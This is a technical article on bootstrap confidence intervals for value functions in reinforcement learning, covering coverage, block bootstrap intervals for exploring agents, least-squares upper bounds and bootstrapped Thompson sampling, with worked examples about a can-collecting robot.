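# Bootstrap confidence intervals for value functions in reinforcement learning, and how far they can be trusted

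## What a confidence interval for a value function claims, and how the bootstrap builds one

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and observing how much reward follows. Most methods estimate a value function, which gives the reward that a given way of acting will collect, on average, from a given starting point. The estimate is based on a finite record of experience, so a second record from the same environment would give a somewhat different number. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that expresses this uncertainty. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, produces the range by resampling or reweighting the recorded data and repeating the estimate on each altered copy.

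An engineer about to install a new controller can use such an interval to judge how poorly it might plausibly perform, and a program that is still learning can use the intervals to focus its trials on the actions whose value is most uncertain. But Efron developed the bootstrap for independent observations, and a learning program's observations are seldom independent. Much of the research on bootstrap intervals for value functions therefore concerns how to change the method, or what to assume, to deal with this dependence.

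### Value functions and temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. One step (state, action, reward, next state) is called a transition, and a run from start to end is called an episode. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

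*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, has an example in which a robot collects empty drinks cans in an office and has to manage its battery. This section uses a smaller version with invented numbers. The robot starts every episode with a full battery and searches for cans. It finds 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and each can is worth a reward of 1. However many it finds, the battery is then still full with probability ½ and low with probability ½. On a low battery, the robot can either go home, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or search again. If it searches, half the time it finds 2 cans and the battery stays low. The other half, the battery dies, the robot has to be rescued for a reward of −3, and the episode ends.

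Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, a reward one step later counts 0.8 times as much, a reward two steps later 0.64 times, and so on. The discounted sum over an episode is the return. If the robot searches twice, finds 2 cans and then 3, and goes home for a reward of 1, the return is 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 1 = 5.04.

The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s when the agent follows that policy. Take the cautious policy, which goes home as soon as the battery is low. Then V(low) = 1. For the full battery, the return splits into the first reward and everything after it, which gives an equation with V on both sides:

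V(full) = 2 + 0.8 × [½ V(full) + ½ V(low)].

The solution is V(full) = 4. The equation is an instance of the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Under the cautious policy, Q(low, go home) = 1, while Q(low, search) = ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 + 0.8 × ½ × 1 = −0.1. Searching once more on a low battery is therefore worse than going home, and the cautious policy is the best one. A reckless policy that always searches has V(low) = −0.83 and V(full) = 2.78.

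These calculations used the true probabilities. An agent that does not have them must estimate V from experience, and the most direct way is to average the returns of many episodes. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does not wait for the episode to end. Sutton (1988) traced its earliest use to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which corrected its evaluation of one position by looking at its evaluation of the next. In the simplest version, which the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* sets out, the agent makes this change after every transition from S to S′ with reward R:

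V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γV(S′) − V(S)].

The term in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The step size α determines how much of that difference the agent removes in each update.

When there are many states, keeping a separate entry for each becomes impractical, so the agent describes states by a few numerical features instead. In the linear version, the estimate is a weighted sum of the features, and TD learning changes each weight by the product of α, the TD error and the feature's value. Suppose the robot has two features, a constant 1 and an indicator that is 1 when the battery is full and 0 when it is low. With weights of 1 and 2, the estimates are V(full) = 3 and V(low) = 1. The robot searches with a full battery, finds 3 cans, and the battery drops to low. The TD error is 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 3 = 0.8. With α = 0.1, both weights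 rise by 0.08, giving V(full) = 3.16 and V(low) = 1.08. V(low) also changed, even though the robot started with a full battery, because the two states share the constant feature.

Sharing information between states can introduce error when there are too few features. If the only feature is a constant, the robot must assign the same value to both states. Given enough data and a suitably shrinking step size, TD learning under the cautious policy then converges to about 3.57, while the true values are 4 and 1. An interval around that estimate would narrow as the data grew and eventually exclude both true values. It could still be a good interval for the number that TD learning converges to.

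Textbooks on reinforcement learning say that TD learning "bootstraps" because it updates one value estimate from another, V(S) from V(S′). This is unrelated to Efron's bootstrap, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) also points out. Below, the word has only its statistical meaning.

### Coverage

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. Under the usual definition, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), if one repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, the fraction of intervals that contain the true quantity would tend towards 95%. This target is called the nominal level, and it can differ considerably from the coverage, which is the fraction of intervals that actually contain the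 true quantity.

For the robot, a researcher could simulate eight episodes, compute a 95% interval for V(full), and repeat this a thousand times with new episodes. If 950 of the intervals contain the true value, 4, coverage is 95%. If only 870 do, coverage is 87%, and the intervals miss the true value 13% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Researchers mostly do this check in simulated environments because it requires knowing the true value. Width matters too, since an interval from minus a million to plus a million would have excellent coverage but be too wide to be useful.

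None of this gives the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true value. In *Bootstrap Methods*, Efron (1979) noted the same limit of the bootstrap, which yields approximate statements about frequencies over repeated samples.

### Efron's bootstrap on eight episodes

Suppose the robot has followed the cautious policy for eight episodes, with returns (to one decimal) of 2.8, 0.8, 3.8, 1.8, 5.0, 4.4, 6.0 and 9.0. The last return came from a lucky episode with four searches. The mean of the eight returns, 4.2, is the estimate of V(full), and we want to know how far it might be from the true value.

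With unlimited data, one could repeatedly collect eight new episodes and see how much the mean varies. Efron's procedure uses the sample in place of the unknown environment, and it has three steps.

1. Treat the eight observed returns as if they were the whole population, each with probability 1/8.
2. Draw eight returns at random from this population, with replacement, so that some episodes appear twice or more and others not at all.
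3. Compute the mean of the drawn returns. Its distribution over many draws, relative to 4.2, serves as an approximation to the distribution of the original estimate relative to the true value.

Three such draws might look like this:

| Sample | Returns | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8, 0.8, 3.8, 1.8, 5.0, 4.4, 6.0, 9.0 | 4.20 |
| Resample 1 | 4.4, 0.8, 0.8, 6.0, 2.8, 5.0, 9.0, 2.8 | 3.95 |
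| Resample 2 | 9.0, 3.8, 9.0, 1.8, 5.0, 4.4, 3.8, 6.0 | 5.35 |
| Resample 3 | 1.8, 2.8, 0.8, 5.0, 3.8, 1.8, 4.4, 2.8 | 2.90 |

The second resample contains the lucky episode twice. The third leaves it out, as about a third of all resamples do. There are 8⁸ equally likely ordered resamples, nearly 17 million, so the exact bootstrap distribution exists, and a computer approximates it with, say, ten thousand random resamples. Using more resamples makes the approximation smoother but adds no information about the robot, and no resample can contain a return that did not occur in the eight episodes.

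The bootstrap standard error is the standard deviation of the resampled means, 0.85. About 2.5% of the means lie below 2.6 and about 2.5% lie above 5.9. The 95% percentile interval runs between these two quantiles, from 2.6 to 5.9.

The reflected interval uses the same resamples to estimate how far the original estimate may be from the true value. Textbooks also call it the basic or pivot interval, and *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) calls it the reverse percentile interval. The upper quantile is 1.7 above the original estimate of 4.2. If a resampled mean can overshoot 4.2 by that much, then 4.2 can overshoot the true value by as much, so the true value may be as low as 2.5. Similarly, the lower quantile is 1.6 below the estimate, so the true value may be as high as 5.8. In general, with estimate V̂, lower quantile q₁ and upper quantile q₂, the percentile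 interval is (q₁, q₂) and the reflected interval is (2V̂ − q₂, 2V̂ − q₁).

Here the two intervals nearly coincide. They differ when the resampled estimates are skewed, because the percentile interval then stretches towards the long tail and the reflected interval stretches away from it. Neither is right in every case. The reflected interval seems to follow more directly from step 3, but it assumes that the errors have the same distribution whatever the true value is. Efron showed how this assumption can mislead, using the median of 13 observations. The percentile interval closely matched the standard interval that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, while the reflected interval was its mirror image. The percentile interval also stays consistent when the scale changes. For example, if all the values are replaced by their logarithms, its ends become the logarithms of the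 old ends.

The reflected interval handles bias better than the percentile interval. Suppose an estimator is 1 too high on average, and the resampled estimates average 1 higher than the original estimate. The percentile interval is then centred about 2 above the true value, while the reflected interval is centred close to it.

A studentized interval divides each bootstrap error by a standard error computed from the same resample, then multiplies the quantiles of these ratios by the standard error computed from the original data. This also accounts for error in estimating the spread.

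With only eight episodes, that allowance makes a substantial difference. The standard interval based on Student's t-distribution runs from 2.0 to 6.4 on these returns, nearly a third wider than the percentile interval. Hesterberg warns that the percentile interval "badly under-covers in small samples". This is partly because the spread of a sample around its own mean understates the spread around the true mean, and partly because the percentile method doesn't allow for the spread itself being an estimate. Hesterberg corrects for the under-coverage by moving the quantiles outwards by a factor that depends on the sample size. For eight observations, his formula replaces the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles with roughly the 0.6% and 99.4% quantiles.

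### Why resampling works for an average of independent data

In the invented environment, the variance of a single return can be calculated exactly as 5.06, so the mean of eight independent returns has a standard error of √(5.06/8), or 0.80. Someone who has only the eight returns doesn't know the true variance, so the bootstrap uses the variance of the observed returns, 5.8, which gives a standard error of 0.85. With eight hundred episodes, the observed variance would be very close to the true one, and the central limit theorem would make both the true distribution of the mean and the bootstrap distribution nearly normal. The errors in both distributions would be centred on zero and have nearly the same variance, so the two would give nearly the same intervals.

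Efron gave a more general version of the argument for data that can take finitely many values. The proportions of each value in the sample scatter around the true probabilities according to a multinomial distribution, which describes repeated independent draws from a set of categories. The proportions in a resample scatter around the sample's proportions in the same way. As the sample grows, its proportions approach the true probabilities, and the two kinds of scatter approach the same normal distribution. If an estimate depends smoothly on the proportions, as a mean does, its error around the true value then has the same limiting distribution as the resampled estimate's error around the original estimate. Statisticians call a bootstrap with this property consistent.

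The argument requires the resampling to imitate the way the data arose, which for Efron meant independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also requires the estimate to change smoothly under small changes in the proportions. The eight returns meet both conditions because every episode starts afresh under the same policy and the estimate is a plain average. But consistency is a large-sample property, so Hesterberg's warning about small samples applies even to consistent bootstraps.

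### Which quantity the interval concerns

Bootstrap intervals in reinforcement learning papers do not all estimate the same quantity, and coverage is defined only once that quantity is specified.

The simplest target is the value of a fixed policy. For the reckless robot with a full battery, the interval should contain 2.78, however bad the policy is. The value of the best policy, which is 4 in this example, is a different target, and estimating it from data also requires working out which policy is best. *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2026) constructs separate intervals for the two targets. It is a mistake to read an interval for the best policy's value as a forecast for the policy actually in use.

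A third quantity an interval can describe is the average of an agent's successive estimates for a state as it learns. If the robot's last three estimates of V(full) were 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3, their average is 3.1. Even a perfect interval for the agent's average estimate may lie far from the true value of 4.

Benchmark papers often bootstrap a learning algorithm's typical score over repeated training runs. The resulting interval concerns how the algorithm performs when someone retrains it from a new random seed, not the value function of any policy. Agarwal and colleagues studied percentile intervals for the median and the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half) across 26 Atari games, and found them reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For the mean score on a single task, Patterson and colleagues gave an example in which ten runs can easily miss a failure that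 affects about one run in twenty.

### What sequential data change

Eight independent episodes under one unchanging policy are close to the best case for the bootstrap. Real records usually differ from this in several ways, and each difference undermines another part of Efron's argument.

Successive observations depend on each other because each transition starts in the state where the previous one ended. Resampling single transitions destroys this dependence. That matters because the variance of an average depends on the correlations between observations as well as on their individual spread (statisticians call the combined quantity the long-run variance). Resampling whole episodes preserves the dependence but needs many episodes. For one long record, the moving block bootstrap resamples stretches of consecutive observations instead.

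The policy that collects the data, called the behaviour policy, may also change in response to earlier observations. A robot that stops searching a corridor after two empty trips will never correct its low estimate of that corridor, whereas two lucky trips would have led to more searches and a better estimate. The number of observations of an action then depends on the rewards that the action happened to give. Su and colleagues allow the behaviour policy to depend on the whole history, but only under conditions on how quickly the past loses its influence and how often the agent returns to each state and action.

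Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a target policy from data that a different behaviour policy collected, and the behaviour policy may rarely take the actions that the target policy favours. Overlap is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the target policy would visit. In the analysis of Su and colleagues, the large-sample variance of an estimated transition probability is inversely proportional to how often its state and action occur, so the variance is ten times as large for a state and action that occur a tenth as often. If an action never occurs in the data, it never occurs in a resample either, so the bootstrap interval doesn't reflect any uncertainty about it.

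Finally, an agent that looks for the best policy uses the same data to choose an action and to estimate that action's value. The action with the highest estimate is often one whose rewards happened to come out well, so its estimate tends to be too high. Efron's argument also requires smoothness, and the maximum over actions has a kink where two actions are equally good.

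## Intervals computed while the agent learns: White and White's block bootstrap, 2010

An agent that computes confidence intervals while it learns can use them to decide what to try next. Leslie Kaelbling set out the basic scheme, interval estimation, in the book *Learning in Embedded Systems* (1993). In the simplest case the agent has two actions, each of which pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The agent counts how often it has tried each action (n) and how often the action paid (x). From these counts it computes the upper end of a confidence interval for the probability of a payment, and it takes the action whose upper end is higher. The formula in Kaelbling's *Associative Reinforcement Learning* (1994) is

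[x/n + z²/(2n) + (z/√n) √((x/n)(1 − x/n) + z²/(4n))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z sets the confidence level and equals 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Suppose the first action has succeeded 60 times in 100 tries and the second 2 times in 5. The second has the lower average, but the upper end of its interval is 0.77, against 0.69 for the first, so the agent tries it again. If it fails twice more, its upper end falls to 0.64 and the agent goes back to the first action. As Kaelbling notes, an upper end can be high because the agent has little data on an action or because the data show that the action is good, and either is a reason to take it.

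The scheme needs separate counts for every situation the agent may meet. Kaelbling tried it on a task with ten binary inputs, which make 1,024 situations. In a run of 3,000 steps, the agent met each situation about three times, and interval estimation performed worst of the methods compared. With continuous states, such as a robot's exact position, the same state almost never recurs, so the counts never build up.

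When rewards are delayed, the agent must judge actions by value estimates. Successive estimates from TD learning depend on each other and shift as the agent learns. Kaelbling conceded that without independence, the statistical methods lose their theoretical basis and become heuristics.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, report that early extensions of interval estimation to these processes used normal intervals and had no formal proofs. Their version estimates transition probabilities from counts, and they proved that with high probability the agent acts nearly optimally on all but a bounded number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows with the square of the number of states, so it gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many.

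### Resampling the learner's own estimates

White and White (2010), in *Interval Estimation for Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms in Continuous-State Domains*, use the agent's own recent estimates as the data, which avoids counting. With a linear Q-function, learning changes the weight vector θ at every step. An agent that has stored its recent weight vectors can compute Q(s, a) under each of them for any state and action, including a state it is seeing for the first time. These values show what the agent would have estimated for that state and action at each recent step.

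Neighbouring values in this history differ by a single update, so resampling them individually would treat near-copies as independent evidence. White and White therefore use the moving block bootstrap. The agent computes an upper bound for one state and action as follows.

1. It computes Q(s, a) under each of the last w weight vectors.
2. It lists every run of l consecutive values. These blocks overlap, and there are w − l + 1 of them.
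3. It draws w/l blocks (rounded down) at random with replacement, joins them, and averages the values.
4. It repeats step 3 B times and finds the α/2 quantile of the averages, where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval.
5. It returns twice the mean of the original w values, minus that quantile.

The last step gives the upper end of a reflected interval. The agent computes this bound for every available action and takes the action with the highest one.

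Suppose the can-collecting robot's last nine estimates of Q(full, search), the value of searching with a full battery, were 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and so on up to 3.8. These form seven overlapping blocks of three, from (3.0, 3.1, 3.2) to (3.6, 3.7, 3.8). One resample might contain the second block twice and the fifth once, for an average of 3.3. Across all possible resamples, the 2.5% quantile of the averages is 3.17. The mean of the nine estimates is 3.4, so the upper bound is 2 × 3.4 − 3.17 = 3.63. Resampling single values would have given an upper bound of 3.57. Blocks give a wider interval because they keep similar values together, so the resampled averages vary more.

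The block length is a compromise, because short blocks break up the dependence and long ones leave few distinct blocks to draw from. White and White mention a common heuristic, the cube root of the number of observations, which gives blocks of about five for a window of 100. *Context-Dependent Upper-Confidence Bounds for Directed Exploration* (Kumaraswamy, Schlegel and colleagues, including both Whites, 2018) restates the algorithm with example settings of w = 100, l = 10 and B = 50. At those settings the quantile in step 4 lies between the lowest and second lowest of the fifty averages, so the bound depends heavily on two random draws. More resamples would make the bound more stable, but the agent has to repeat the whole calculation for every action at every step.

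### The coverage theorem

White and White also proved that, under seven assumptions, a one-sided moving block bootstrap interval has a coverage error of o(n^(−1/2)), where n is the number of observations and coverage error is the gap between an interval's actual coverage and its nominal level. For intervals based on the normal distribution, this error is of order n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. The block bootstrap interval's error shrinks faster, and with enough data it becomes negligible next to that of a normal interval.

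The proof follows one that the statistician Soumendra Lahiri published in 1992 for dependent data whose distribution changes over time. It uses an Edgeworth expansion, which writes the distribution of the average as a normal distribution plus a series of ever smaller corrections. The bootstrap reproduces the largest correction, while the normal interval includes none of them.

Lahiri's setting allowed White and White to let the policy change during learning and even depend on the intervals themselves, which was new. They assume that the next weight vector depends only on the last k weight vectors and states (the k-order Markov property). An agent satisfies this if it chooses actions using bounds computed from its last k weight vectors. The other conditions are harder to meet, although White and White describe them as mild.

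One is strong mixing, which means that what happens in the environment now is nearly independent of what happens much later. This fails for a robot that can fall down a staircase and stay on the lower floor permanently. *Block Sampling under Strong Dependence* explains that when dependence fades too slowly, a sum of observations may not approach a normal distribution, and its spread may not grow with the square root of n.

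For the learner's estimates, White and White make a stricter assumption, that two estimates of Q(s, a) sufficiently far apart in time are independent. In TD learning with a table of values and a step size of 0.1, each update keeps nine tenths of the old estimate, so after 50 updates of the same entry about half a percent of the original remains. Estimates that far apart may be close enough to independent, though they are not strictly so. The approximation can fail completely when the agent chooses its own actions. Once the robot stops entering a corridor, its estimates for that corridor stop changing, so they are identical even a million steps apart.

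The theorem also excludes learning rates that depend on time, because the next weight vector would then depend on the time step as well as on the recent past. White and White answer that the rate can still adapt to changes in the weights, which they consider more principled. But the usual way to make TD learning converge is to shrink the learning rate on a schedule. With a rate of 1/t, an estimate is a plain average of all observations so far, and the averages after 1,000 and 2,000 independent observations have a correlation of 0.71. With a fixed rate, old observations lose their influence, but the estimates never stop fluctuating. Their average over n steps becomes more precise as n grows, so the interval around it narrows, but the latest estimate, which the agent would normally act on, stays as noisy as before.

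An eligibility trace is a fading record of recently visited states that lets one TD error correct the estimates for all of them. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how slowly it fades. Traces also break the k-order Markov assumption, because they reach back to the start of the episode. White and White argue that the distant part of a trace has little effect when k is large, which is reasonable for moderate λ but less so for λ near 1.

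The algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways that don't depend on the environment. The theorem requires the block length to grow with n, but more slowly than n^(1/4), and the cube-root heuristic makes it grow faster. For 10,000 observations, the heuristic gives blocks of about 22, while the fourth root is 10. The gap matters little at any one sample size, because the theorem allows any constant factor, but the proof doesn't cover someone who follows the heuristic as data accumulate. It also doesn't cover an agent that stores only a fixed window of w vectors, because its n stops growing.

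The second mismatch is that the theorem is about a studentized interval, but the algorithm returns the reflected bound of step 5. White and White call their formula "percentile-t (studentized)", but it does not divide anything by a standard error. A one-sided bootstrap interval normally needs studentizing to converge faster than one based on the normal approximation, so the proved rate does not apply to the bound that the agent computes.

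### An interval for the average past estimate

Even if every assumption held, the interval would not be an interval for the value of a policy. The quantity that White and White define as their target is

f̄ₙ(s, a) = (1/n) Σₜ E[Qₜ(s, a)],

where Qₜ is the estimate at step t and the expectation covers all the ways in which learning could have gone up to that step. In words, it is the learner's average expected estimate over its own history. They chose it because the estimates have no single mean to aim at, since their distribution changes as the agent learns.

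The robot's nine rising estimates show how far this can be from what an engineer would want to know. The full reflected interval, 3.17 to 3.63, lies below both the latest estimate, 3.8, and the true value under the cautious policy, 4. An agent that relies on upper bounds to stay optimistic would be more pessimistic here than one that used its latest estimate. The upper bound lags like this whenever estimates rise steadily, as they do when an agent starts from low values and gradually discovers a reward.

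The problem is worse when the learner's estimates are stable but wrong, because the interval is then narrow as well as misplaced. If the robot's only feature is a constant and the step size is small and fixed, its estimates under the cautious policy stay close to 3.57. The interval for a low battery does too, although the true value is 1. Resampling past estimates shows only how much they vary, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

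When the policy is also changing, earlier estimates describe earlier policies, so the average mixes the values of several policies, perhaps none of which the agent still uses. The interval's width is probably best read as a measure of how much an estimate has recently varied. This is useful to an agent deciding where to explore, perhaps even if the interval doesn't have correct coverage for any quantity.

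### Features that have never been active

The same reliance on past estimates causes problems in parts of the environment the agent has not visited. Many learners with continuous states use tile coding, which lays several offset grids over the state space and gives each cell, or tile, a feature that equals 1 when the state is inside the tile and 0 otherwise. An update changes only the weights of the active tiles, so a tile the agent has never entered keeps its initial weight.

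If all the active tiles at a new state are like this, every stored weight vector gives the same value for Q(s, a). Every block and every resampled average then has that value too, so the interval has zero width even though the agent has learned nothing about that state. White and White noted this problem, writing that the samples "erroneously indicate low variance".

Their remedy is to bootstrap each weight separately, using only the last w values recorded when that weight changed, and then add up the upper bounds of the active weights. They call the resulting interval reasonable but unproven. They argue that updates to different weights are independent given the past, but this is not true of tiles that are active together, because a single TD error changes all their weights at once.

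Adding up the bounds gives the right width only if the weights always move together. If eight active weights were independent and equally uncertain, the sum would put the bound almost three times too far above the estimate (√8 ≈ 2.8). For exploration, an interval that is too wide is usually less harmful than one that is too narrow, since the agent just explores more than it needs to. But the remedy does not help with a weight that has never changed, because it has no history to resample, so the agent still depends on an initial value high enough to attract it.

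### Three experiments

White and White tested the bounds in three simulated tasks, averaging over 30 runs in each. They used Sarsa(λ), a form of TD learning for Q-functions that uses eligibility traces, with tiles as features. Their theorem excludes eligibility traces, and they had no proof for sparse features such as tiles. They describe the work as preliminary and the implementation as naive.

In the first task, the agent moves around a plane that contains two goals. One goal always pays 1. The other, which they call the flashing goal, pays 100, −100, 5, −5 or 50 with equal probability, for an average of 10. All other steps pay nothing, and random noise perturbs the agent's movement 10% of the time. White and White compared their method with four alternatives, each at its best parameter setting:

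| How the agent explores | Result within 200 episodes |
|---|---|
| Takes a random action with a small probability | Slowly settles on the small goal |
| Starts with high value estimates | Slowly settles on the small goal, or favours neither if the initial values are higher |
| Takes actions at random, better ones more often (softmax) | Goes to the small goal in most runs |
| Uses normal upper bounds | Prefers the flashing goal, but more slowly than with the bootstrap |
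| Uses bootstrap upper bounds | Settles on the flashing goal and collects the most reward |

Ordinary learners fail to settle on the flashing goal because two visits in five bring a loss, and one −100 can keep an agent away for a long time. The bootstrap agent was the only one that converged to this better goal, but it is less clear that it did so by estimating the goal's value well. The flashing reward has a standard deviation of 66, so even 200 visits, one in every episode, would leave a standard error of 4.7 on an average that exceeds the small goal's by 9. An agent that simply prefers noisy rewards would have made the same choice with less evidence. The experiment had no flashing goal with an average below 1, which would have separated the two explanations. Kumaraswamy and colleagues later built a miniature version with one state and two actions, in which the noisier action is also the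 better one.

The second task is Cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up. Here White and White used the bounds to set λ at each step, not to guide exploration. They set it from a running average of recent upper bounds, reasoning that an uncertain agent should apply its errors to steps further back. This performed almost as well as the best fixed λ, which matters because Sarsa is sensitive to λ on this task. When they used normal intervals to set λ, the results were worse than with any fixed value they tried.

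In the third task, the agent learned to reach a goal with a reward of 10, with a penalty of 1 for every step. After 150 episodes, White and White moved the goal to a place within 50 steps of the old one and cut the old goal's reward to 0. The bootstrap agent found the new goal in 70% of runs. In the others it kept going to the old goal, which still ended the episode and so stopped the step penalties. An agent that started with high value estimates and always took the action with the highest estimate never found the new goal. Its initial optimism could not return after learning had removed it, whereas an interval can widen again when rewards change.

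The three results are evidence that the bounds make a useful exploration signal, but they are not evidence about coverage, which White and White did not measure in any task. They could have measured it by running the learner many times, averaging its estimates to approximate f̄ₙ, and counting how many of the intervals contained that average. Thirty runs would have been too few, because the standard error of a measured coverage near 95% would be about 4 percentage points. The bootstrap did better than normal intervals in both comparisons, but White and White do not report whether their normal intervals allowed for dependence between estimates, so the advantage may have come from the blocks, the shape of the bootstrap distribution, or both.

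### A bound for the TD solution

In 2018, Kumaraswamy and colleagues wrote that computing confidence intervals for Q-functions "has remained an open problem". Their method, upper-confidence least squares (UCLS), does not use the bootstrap and has a different target, the weight vector w* to which TD learning would converge under a fixed policy. This target depends on the policy and the features, not on the path that learning took, but it may differ from the true value. For the robot with one constant feature, the target would still be 3.57.

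UCLS estimates w* by least squares. In the simplest case, without traces, TD learning comes to rest when the TD errors, each multiplied by the features of the state and action where it occurred, average to zero. For a linear Q-function this condition is a set of linear equations, Aw = b, in which A comes from the observed features and b from the observed rewards. The agent can solve it directly for its estimate ŵ. Each reward equals what w* predicts plus some noise, so ŵ equals w* plus A⁻¹ times the average of the noise multiplied by the features. All the uncertainty is in that last term. If C is the expected product of the term with its own transpose, then for a state and action with features x, with probability at least 1 − p,

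xᵀw* ≤ xᵀŵ + √(1 + 1/p) √(xᵀCx),

apart from a remainder that disappears once there are enough data to invert A.

The bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can be far from its mean, given only its variance. It therefore doesn't require the observations to be independent or normally distributed, but it is loose. For p = 0.05 the multiplier is 4.6, compared with 1.6 for a one-sided normal bound. Kumaraswamy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tuning p.

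This bound lets the noise vary with the state and action instead of assuming one noise level for the whole environment, so the agent can stop exploring predictable regions after a few visits. In River Swim, where a fish can drift downstream to a small reward or swim upstream to a large one, the version with a single noise level overestimated the variance and performed poorly. UCLS reached the best policy at every value of p in the same range.

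The proof applies to a fixed policy and the true C. An exploring agent has neither, so it tracks both with averages that favour recent data. The problem of unvisited regions then returns, because features that have not yet been active contribute zeros to the running average, which lowers their estimated variance. Kumaraswamy and colleagues correct this by updating an entry of C only when both of its features have recently been active, and by resetting the starting variance of every feature to the largest value seen so far. An unvisited region then looks at least as uncertain as the most uncertain region the agent knows, which White and White's per-weight bootstrap could not ensure.

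They also wrote that it was unclear how many value functions an agent using the 2010 method would need to store, and that the number might be large. They had the same doubt about Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value functions on different resamples of the data. In their experiments, resampling whole weight vectors worked as well as the per-weight remedy, so they kept only the whole-vector version, the one with a proof.

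The comparison covered three small tasks with 50,000 steps per run, and averaged results over 100 runs in River Swim and 200 in each of the others. UCLS had the best final performance in all three. The bootstrap learned about as fast as UCLS in one of them, Puddle World, where every step gives a negative reward, so an initial value of zero is already optimistic. Kumaraswamy and colleagues note that bootstrap methods can otherwise lack optimism, because they depend on high or varied initial values to start exploring. Like the 2010 experiments, these measured how well the agents performed, not how often the bounds held.

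*Bootstrapping Upper Confidence Bound (2019)* addresses validity for bandits, the setting Kaelbling began with, which has actions but no changing states. Its method puts random weights on the observed rewards and adds an explicit correction to the bootstrap quantile, so that the upper bound is valid for a finite number of observations and not only in the limit.

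## Bootstrapped ensembles that decide what to explore: Bootstrapped DQN and its successors

White and White's agent computes an upper bound for every action and takes the action with the highest bound. A Thompson sampling agent instead keeps a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of an action is, given a prior belief and the data so far. Before each decision, it draws one value per action at random from the posterior and takes the action with the highest draw.

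An action with little data has a wide posterior, so the value sampled for it is sometimes high enough that the agent tries it again. But computing the posterior is intractable for a neural network with many thousands of weights. Osband and Van Roy (2015), in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, proposed using a bootstrap replicate in place of a posterior sample. A replicate is the estimate the agent gets by fitting the model to one resample of its data, so anyone who can fit the model can produce one.

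The replacement is exact in the simplest case, where each action gives a reward of 1 or 0 and the prior belief is that every probability of getting a 1 is equally plausible. The agent adds one artificial reward of 1 and one of 0 to an action's record, gives every reward in the record a random weight from an exponential distribution, and computes the weighted average. Osband and Van Roy showed that this average is a draw from the posterior, so performance guarantees for Thompson sampling carry over. The two artificial rewards are essential early on but hardly matter once there are hundreds of real ones.

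### An action that is never tried again

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and action B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so B is better on average. An agent tries each action once. From then on, it resamples the rewards recorded for each action, without adding artificial ones, and takes the action with the higher resampled mean.

With probability 0.4, B's first reward is 0. Every resample of that single reward has a mean of 0, so A always has the higher estimate. The agent never tries B again and loses 0.1 on every later step. Averaged over all agents, the loss is at least 400 over 10,000 steps.

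In these runs, the bootstrap interval for B is the single point 0. The agent collects no more data on B, so the interval never changes, and its coverage stays at or below 60% however long the experiment lasts.

Osband and Van Roy used a harsher example, in which one action always gives a reward of 0.01 and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.02. An agent that uses only real data gets stuck on the worse action 98% of the time. In their simulations, adding two artificial observations per decision solved the problem, and the choice between Efron's resampling and random weights made little difference.

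Trying every action several times at the start makes this failure rarer but does not eliminate it. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2018) proves that the plain bootstrap's expected loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even if the agent first tries each action k times. With five forced tries of B, all five rewards are 0 in about 1% of runs, and the agents in those runs are stuck permanently.

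### Artificial rewards and a corrected upper bound

Kveton and colleagues' remedy, Giro, adds artificial rewards to the agent's record. For each real reward between 0 and 1, the agent also records *a* rewards of 1 and *a* rewards of 0, where the number *a* is a setting. With *a* = 1, the unlucky agent's record for B is (0, 0, 1), and its record for A is (0.5, 0, 1). If it resamples three rewards from each, B has the higher mean 24% of the time, so the agent soon goes back to B.

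For rewards of 1 or 0, they proved that Giro's expected loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, provided a is above about 0.71. They describe this as the first proof to justify exploring with the ordinary, nonparametric bootstrap. The bound includes a factor of about e²⁴ when a = 1, so it is of little use for estimating losses over any realistic number of steps. In simulations with ten actions and 10,000 steps, Giro still lost less than UCB1, a standard algorithm based on upper confidence bounds.

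Giro's artificial rewards accumulate along with the real ones, so their influence never fades. If an action's true mean is μ, the resampled means settle around (μ + a)/(2a + 1). For a = 1, that is 0.533 for B and 0.5 for A. The actions are still in the right order, which is all the agent needs to choose between them. But an interval made from Giro's resamples would narrow around 0.533 and eventually exclude B's true mean of 0.6. Multiplying the resampled means by 3 and subtracting 1 would undo the shift, but B's interval would then be about 1.8 times too wide because the artificial rewards add variation.

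*Bootstrapping Upper Confidence Bound* aims to give a valid upper bound. The agent multiplies each reward's deviation from the average by +1 or −1 at random and averages the results. It repeats this many times and takes a high quantile of these averages. The upper bound is the sum of the average reward, this quantile and a correction.

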